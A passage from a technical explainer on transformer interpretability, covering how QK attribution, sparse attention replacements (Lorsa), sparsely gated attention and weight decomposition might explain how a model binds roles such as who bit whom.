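Many current models tell positions apart with rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the word's position. The attention score then depends on the distance between the two words, which no feature of the residual stream represents. Kamath and colleagues' formula is for attention without this rotation, though they expect the approach to extend to it. Franco and colleagues apply the rotation to the token vectors first, which makes the calculation exact for models such as Pythia and Gemma 2. Distance still affects each contribution but has no separate contribution of its own. A head might therefore prefer the nearer of two nouns, which in the four test sentences would look like a preference for the noun after the verb. The list of pairs might then contain only ordinary noun features and not explain why the head preferred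 that noun.

The number of pairs is another difficulty, since 100 active features on each side give 10,000 products. A few products may stand out if the dictionary has one feature for each relevant cue, but it might not. In the small model of *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, the SAE spread the parts of each fact's address over several features. If a query and a key each spread a role cue evenly over three features, the score of 4 becomes nine products of about 0.44. Each would be easy to overlook, and the label "the one bitten" would not fit any of them.

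Errors also compound, because each term multiplies a query-side component by a key-side component. Suppose features account for 80 percent of what a head uses from each side. Feature pairs and bias terms then account for only 64 percent of the score, or 2.56 of the 4, and the rest involves an error on at least one side. In the study of harmful multiple-choice questions, Anthropic found that error components interacted with the "refuse and redirect" feature in ways it has not worked out. ACC++ avoids these errors because it doesn't use a dictionary, but it doesn't trace why an MLP wrote a signal, so if an MLP computes "noun after the verb", the trace stops at that MLP.

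A feature pair that explains one prompt may not describe what the head does in general. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Its top feature pairs suggested that it did so for any year from 1000 to 1999, but when they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. They also found that the head that selects multiple-choice answers used entirely different pairs on other texts. Those pairs seemed to share a broader pattern of finding content that the model had marked as relevant. If a head like this finds who was bitten, the role may come from whatever marked the noun, and the researcher would also have to trace that mark back through the sentence.

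## Can attention itself be made part of the graph?

QK attribution explains why a particular head attended where it did, but it uses the model's existing heads as its units of analysis. That is a weakness if a head does more than one thing, as Haiku's multiple-choice head does. Researchers have tried three ways to make the parts of attention easier to interpret: replacing each attention layer with thousands of small units, retraining the model so that its heads attend to very few words, and splitting its weight matrices into pieces.

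### Why single heads are hard to label

The leading explanation is attention superposition. A model may need more kinds of lookup than it has heads, so several heads share one lookup and one head takes part in several. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence from earlier work. Heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" also complete acronyms, and one attempt to interpret GPT-2's heads failed for more than 90 percent of them.

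In *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a sparse substitute with 100,000 features for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. Each feature reads at one position and writes at another, using its own weighted mixture of the real heads' attention patterns. They then trained a version in which every feature had to use a single head. For the same reconstruction error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often linked unrelated words. In a separate experiment, a dictionary trained on the heads of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two single-layer dictionaries, so some lookups seem to extend across layers as well. The team describes these results as preliminary.

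The role-binding heads in the worked example may therefore be too simple. Suppose two heads together identify who was bitten, and each gives 0.6 of its attention to "man" and 0.4 to "dog". Neither pattern looks like a lookup on its own, but their combined attention to "man" is 0.4 higher than to "dog".

### Replacing attention with sparse units

Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which He and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, does for an attention layer what a transcoder does for an MLP. It replaces the layer's heads with thousands of units, each of which moves only one kind of information. A unit has a vector $w_v$ for reading and a vector $w_o$ for writing. Its activation at position $i$ is

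$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v^\top x_j)$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the unit's own attention weight. The unit then writes $z_i w_o$ to the residual stream. At each position, only the units with the largest activations count, and the rest contribute nothing. Because $z_i$ is a sum over positions, a researcher can see how much of it came from each earlier word.

In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues replaced the 12 heads of each layer with about 6,000 units, 64 of them active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced 32 heads with about 32,000 units, 128 of them active. Both versions have eight times as many parameters as the layers they replace.

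The units are much simpler than heads in what they copy, but not in how they choose where to attend. He and colleagues found that quality fell considerably when they reduced the dimensions of the QK circuit, so they kept it at full size and let groups of 64 or 128 units share one set of query and key weights. Jermyn and colleagues also had trouble simplifying the QK side. They trained a wide replacement layer to have simple QK and OV circuits, and it produced some interpretable heads but stalled on training problems. They also tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of one query feature and one key feature, but couldn't get close to the real patterns with a reasonable number of active features. In almost every variant, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of what the method recovered. Real heads are evidently harder to take apart than the role head in the worked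 example, which would need only two query-key pairs, "active clause" with "noun after the verb" and "passive clause" with "noun before the verb".

Sharing query and key weights suits role binding well. The role head would become a group of units that all attend to the one bitten, with one unit copying "man" and another copying "dog". After "The dog bit the man", the "man" unit has an activation of $0.982 \times 1 = 0.982$. If its writing vector adds 10 to the logit of "man" per unit of activation, it adds 9.82. The "dog" unit's activation is 0.018, which is probably too small to count. After "The man bit the dog", the two activations swap. The reader could therefore see from the active units which noun the group attended to, and look in the shared QK circuit for the reason.

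He and colleagues tested whether the units were interpretable by having a language model explain them and scoring the explanations. In 24 comparisons with SAE features from Pythia, Lorsa scored higher in six, lower in three, and about the same in 15. One unit specialises in copying the word "you" when an earlier passage suggests that it comes next. It corresponds about equally to two of Pythia's heads, and about a quarter of all the units likewise draw on more than one head.

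Their closest example of a role is arithmetic in Llama. For the prompt "36+62=", three units fetch the first number and three others fetch the second. The units for the first number respond to numbers from 27 to 43, to last digits of 4, 5 or 6, and to last digits of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. The model thus keeps the two numbers apart, as it would have to do with the biter and the one bitten. But the units depend on each number's position, and since 62+36 has the same sum, swapping the numbers can't show whether the model needs to tell them apart.

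A Lorsa layer can also reproduce an attention layer's output while attending to different words, because it is trained to match the output and not the attention pattern. He et al. report that its QK circuits are not simply copies of the original ones. Suppose the model has a role head, but nine in ten of the relevant training sentences are active. A group of Lorsa units that always attends to the noun after the verb would reproduce the head's output on the active sentences and fail only on the passive ones. The group's QK circuit would then describe a position head that the model doesn't have.

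### Complete replacement models

A graph needs transcoders for the MLPs as well. OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team that developed Lorsa, combines the two in what it calls complete replacement models. The project page for *Llamascopium*, the team's software package, dates the team's report, *Bridging the Attention Gap*, to February 12, 2026. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that users of Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools, could generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Each layer has about 16,000 Lorsa units, with 64 active at a time.

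These graphs do trace the QK side. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, selecting a Lorsa node shows the features that contributed most to its attention, both individually and as query-key pairs. QK attribution explains a head's attention in the same way, but a Lorsa node has a single, narrow function.

Adding attention nodes without this information helps much less. Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers and put the features into graphs next to cross-layer transcoders. The new nodes showed the layer and position where attention had acted, but they often resembled features already in the graph or ones a reader could have guessed. The nodes did not show why any head attended where it did.

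On the dog-and-man prompts, a complete replacement model could show the "man" unit as a node and list "asks for the one bitten, active clause" with "noun after the verb" as its main pair. On the passive "The man was bitten by the dog", the list should change to "noun before the verb" if the unit tracks roles. Readers would have to open the node to see this. Pruning that counts only the graph's linear edges could still remove a feature that acts only by directing attention, even though the pair list names it.

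The example in the Neuronpedia announcement is the Dallas prompt, which has no roles to swap. No published graph of this kind for a role-swapped pair has turned up. Making one would be easy, since the tool is public and the prompts are short.

### Why error nodes grow

Replacing attention introduces error that freezing it avoids. In the standard graph, only the MLPs need error nodes, because the local replacement model reuses the real attention weights and OV circuits. A Lorsa layer reproduces the real attention output imperfectly, so it needs its own, which doubles the number of error nodes.

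Lorsa also lengthens the paths, which lowers the replacement score. With 80 percent of each node's input coming from non-error nodes, a three-step path keeps about half of its influence free of errors. If that path crosses between words twice, Lorsa adds a step for each crossing. The error-free share then falls to $0.8^5$, or 33 percent, if the Lorsa units are as good as the transcoder features. Even if 90 percent of each Lorsa unit's input came from non-error nodes, the share would be 41 percent.

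Errors also build up, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which passes an early layer's error to every later layer. This build-up led Kamath and colleagues to use SAEs on the residual stream instead.

Readers can't detect this from the final answer, because the error nodes make it correct no matter how little the units explain. The replacement score is a better guide, but the Neuronpedia announcement doesn't give one for Qwen3-1.7B.

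For role binding, though, an error that shows up in the graph is better than a hidden assumption. If Lorsa replaced a role head with a position unit, the unit would fetch "dog" after "The man was bitten by the dog", while the model answers "man". The error node would have to cancel "dog" and supply "man", and its large edge to the answer would show that the explanation had failed. A frozen graph draws a clean edge from "man" to the answer, with no such warning.

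### Training a model to attend to less

Another approach leaves attention layers in place and changes the model so that they are easier to read. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, from December 2025, adds a gate to every connection between two words. The gate is either open or closed, and it multiplies the ordinary attention weight:

$$\text{new weight}_{ij} = g_{ij}\,A_{ij}, \qquad P(g_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_{ij}}}$$

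Here $s_{ij}$ is the attention score, computed from the same query and key as before. Training then reduces the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Training puts more weight on closing gates when the loss is below the limit and less when it is above.

The researchers applied this to GPT-2 and to OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its connections and OLMo kept 0.44 percent. A head reading 64 tokens, the length used for GPT-2, can make 2,080 connections to the current or an earlier token, so 0.22 percent is about five. The loss rose from 3.48 to a target of 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 in OLMo. The sparse OLMo performed about as well as the original on a range of benchmarks.

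To see whether sparsity made the models easier to explain, the team looked for the smallest set of components that accounted for 90 percent of a model's preference for the right answer. Circuits in the sparse models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections. When the task was to copy a string of letters, nearly all the heads in GPT-2's circuit showed the offset pattern of induction heads. The team also built attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders. Only a few heads carried each edge in these graphs, so the team could identify them.

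The gates also change what an attention score means. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so in the worked example, scores of 4 for "man" and 0 for "dog" give the same attention as 104 and 100. A gate depends on the score itself. A score of 4 opens it with probability 0.98, and a score of 0 opens it half the time. To keep the gate for "dog" closed 98% of the time, training has to push its score down to about −4. This makes a score easier to interpret by itself, because the pairs of features that raise or lower it directly determine whether the model reads that word at all.

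After sparse training, the last word of each dog-and-man prompt might keep an attention connection to only one of the two nouns. Swapping the roles would move that connection to the other noun, so the attention pattern would show which noun the model had selected. Explaining the selection would still require tracing the attention score with QK attribution, though for fewer heads, because attribution graphs of the sparse model take the pattern as given, just as ordinary ones do.

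The main drawback is that the graph explains a different model, which matters particularly for roles. A role head needs information about whether the sentence is passive, and this has to travel from "was" or "by" to the words that use it. Training penalizes each connection that carries it. If agents usually come first in the training text, a model could drop those connections, rely on position, and stay within the permitted loss. This is only a possibility, but benchmarks of general ability might not reveal it. Anyone who uses a sparse model to study roles should first compare its answers on passives with those of the original. I found no such comparison, and no graph of a role-swapped pair from a sparse model.

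### Splitting the weights

A third group of methods takes apart the matrices that compute queries, keys, values and outputs. *interpreting lm parameters* gives the motivation: attention heads, like neurons, don't always correspond to single computations. In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, introduced a version that they call ASPD. It approximates the effect of a weight matrix $W$ on an activation $x_t$ as a sum of small components:

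$$W x_t \approx \sum_c g_{t,c}\,(v_c^\top x_t)\,u_c$$

Component $c$ reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$. Its gate $g_{t,c}$ is 1 when a matching feature is active in the residual stream and 0 otherwise. The features and components are trained together, so each component comes with a feature that helps explain it.

If both the query matrix and the key matrix consist of such components, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of them. Writing $e_c$ for the gated reading $g_{t,c}(v_c^\top x_t)$, and leaving out a constant,

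$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_{c}\sum_{c'} e_c(x_i)\; e_{c'}(x_j)\; u_c^\top u_{c'}$$

where $c$ runs over query components and $c'$ over key components, and the product uses only the part of each vector that belongs to the head in question. This has the same form as QK attribution. The difference is that each term now belongs to particular pieces of the weights, and researchers can delete those pieces and see where the head attends without them.

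Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 such matrices in GPT-2 small into 6,144 components each, and used the result to explain indirect object identification. Their prompt was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". Earlier researchers had worked out which heads matter. The table lists the component pairs that Cao and colleagues found for one head of each main type.

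| Type of head | Attends from | Attends to | Query component | Key component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | first "John" | follows a name | names |
| Duplicate token | second "John" | first "John" | "John" | "John" |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | names | token after a name |
| S-inhibition | "to" | second "John" | preposition | names and pronouns, stronger if repeated |
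| Name mover | "to" | "Mary" | prepositions, verbs connected to a person | name |

Deleting these pairs weakened or shifted each head's attention. The duplicate-token and induction heads both write information that John's name has appeared before. The S-inhibition head, which keeps the model from repeating the subject, reads this information at the second "John" and passes its result to the name mover's query.

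The account is least complete at the step most important for binding. The name mover has to attend more to "Mary" than to "John", but its key component is "name", which fits both. A query can give the two names different scores only if their keys differ, so something besides the label must separate them, perhaps how strongly the component fires. Cao and colleagues also rank the pairs by absolute size, so the ranking doesn't distinguish pairs that increase attention to a name from pairs that decrease it.

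The information the head copies is no more specific. The most important value component at "Mary" represents "female, woman", and it mainly promotes female names and suppresses male ones. This is enough to distinguish Mary from John but would not distinguish Mary from Susan. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they found no component specific to Mary, and none for "token after John" in the induction head. They suggest that more components per matrix might help. They didn't try the version of the prompt with three different names.

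Cao and colleagues measured how the deletions changed the head's attention, but not whether GPT-2 stopped answering "Mary", so the deletions are a weaker test than they seem. In a larger test, on one output matrix in Qwen3-8B, they deleted the components that most affected a chosen feature. The effect on that feature was 6.7 times as concentrated as with random deletions, but it still made up only about 5 percent of the total change across all features, so editing a component can also substantially change other features.

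One reason this method would suit role binding is that the components it found tend to be general, such as "token after a name", and a component for "noun after the verb" would be equally general. In the worked example, deleting that component from the key matrix would distinguish a role head from a position head. With a role head, both nouns in active sentences would score 0, making the two answers equally likely, but the head would still get the passives right by using "noun before the verb". A position head depends on "noun after the verb" in every sentence, so it would lose its preference in the passives too.

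Cao and colleagues did not run this kind of test, and it appears that no one else has. GPT-2 small may also be the wrong model for it, because Denning and colleagues found only weak traces of agent and patient in its hidden units. A failure to find role components there could therefore mean that the model hardly uses them.
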